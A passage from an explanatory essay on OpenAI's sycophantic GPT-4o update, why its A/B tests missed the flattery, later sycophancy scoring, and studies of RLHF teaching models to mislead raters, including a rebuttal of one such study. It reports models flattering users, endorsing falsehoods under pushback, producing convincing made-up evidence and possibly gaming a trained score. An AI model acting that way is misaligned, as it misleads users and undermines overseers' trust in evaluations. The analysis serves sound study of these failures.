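The A/B test could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one because it relied on much the same information as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval, then checked whether users approved, so either kind of model would have passed. Most of the offline evaluations did not depend on users' opinions, but they measured things other than flattery.

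Sycophancy is hard to measure, but that only partly excuses OpenAI. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI was using its own sycophancy score by August 2025. Lack of expertise explains even less, since OpenAI's specialist testers had noticed that something was wrong. But they had only an impression to weigh against percentages, like the engineering leader in Beck's story who had to speak after a sales report.

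Incentives probably mattered more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025. HH did well on this measure, so anyone who wanted to delay it was arguing against growth. If the delay had prevented a problem, nobody would have seen the problem, and the person who argued for the delay would have had little evidence that it was worthwhile.

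### What OpenAI and others did next

OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI soon began scoring responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but a model trained on a score may improve on it partly by learning patterns in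 how responses are scored. In a more independent check, psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects to improve ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reports. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Altman's memo referred to the kind of user signals that had helped make GPT-4o popular. ChatGPT collected these signals by showing people pairs of responses millions of times a day.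 Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests.

OpenAI meanwhile brought in more outside judgement. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, the company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. A year later, Tom's Hardware France reported in *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, was facing at least 13 lawsuits, and had developed a new evaluation with more than 80 licensed experts. The research group Transluce found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusions and dependence less.

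OpenAI again let online results outweigh a warning when it released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the updated model's responses met OpenAI's rules, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the company released it anyway because tests with real users had found no increase in bad responses, and promised to keep watching. This time OpenAI was looking for bad responses instead of counting approval, and the simulations were deliberately hard. Still, an online test can easily miss a change in something rare. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, a test of 50,000 conversations should contain about five such cases, and an increase to seven could easily be chance.

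Outsiders can't easily tell whether testers' impressions now carry more weight, because companies seldom announce a release they decided against. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In November 2026 the University of Cincinnati described a study in which chatbots gave in to repeated pushback and endorsed obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).

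### Training on ratings from people who cannot check

ChatGPT's users could at least have recognised flattery if they had thought about it. People who rate a long argument or a complicated program may be unable to tell whether it is right. Their ratings matter because of a common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate a model's responses, or choose the better of two.
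2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings.
3. They train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is a proxy for people's ratings, which are a proxy for quality. If people tend to accept confident arguments, a model can raise its score by sounding confident.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with small models that are now well out of date. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students who had programmed in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their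 own tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on users' choices between two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
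|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but the share that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the worst case, the raters' verdicts were less accurate than chance. The raters had a reason to be careful, since they earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, but those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the rater wrote. In the other task, answers from the trained model contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions.

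The raters on the first task probably lacked time more than ability. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. A promotion committee with capable members would have the same problem if it spent only three minutes on a long document.

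*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. They examined the code and found that it had cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. For most questions, the model lacked the text it needed to answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

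They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on several features of the set-up. Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check it.

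Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups, without human raters, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. But their work makes the size of that effect a bad guide to what happens when a developer gives the model and its judge enough information. They also distinguish paid raters from users, and accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading systems.

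Later studies support that concern about users. In 2026 Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published a study in *Science* of 11 leading models and 2,405 people. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. A single sycophantic exchange made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude, where conversations that risked weakening users' own judgement or control received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

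Sharma and colleagues found that paid raters, too, were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

### The case for user ratings

The great advantage of user ratings over expert judgement is their volume. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a thousand of them rated one response each week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week. At five minutes per response, a specialist would need more than 20 years of full-time work to assess them all.

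The ratings also come from the people ChatGPT is for. Users know better than any specialist whether a reply answered their question or was too long to be useful, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also exposed the problem with the April update within two days by complaining in words. OpenAI could learn from those complaints what was wrong, which it could not have learned from a count of thumbs.

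Experts' impressions are often mistaken. The experienced developers in METR's study misjudged how fast they worked with AI. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people check an AI grader's verdicts on factual claims. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the grader was better at finding errors than they were.

A company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would lose many good ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of the 10 bad ones and 27 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of the 35 updates they doubted, or 23%, would be bad. Their unease is therefore a weak reason to cancel an update, but it is a good reason to spend another week finding out what bothers them, especially when hundreds of millions of people will use the update. In April 2025 OpenAI could have asked its testers for examples and checked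 how often the HH update flattered people.

OpenAI now uses some feedback in this more careful way. One of its tests for GPT-5.6 reuses prompts from conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI uses these reports only to choose the prompts, and an AI grader with web access checks whether the new model's answers are correct.
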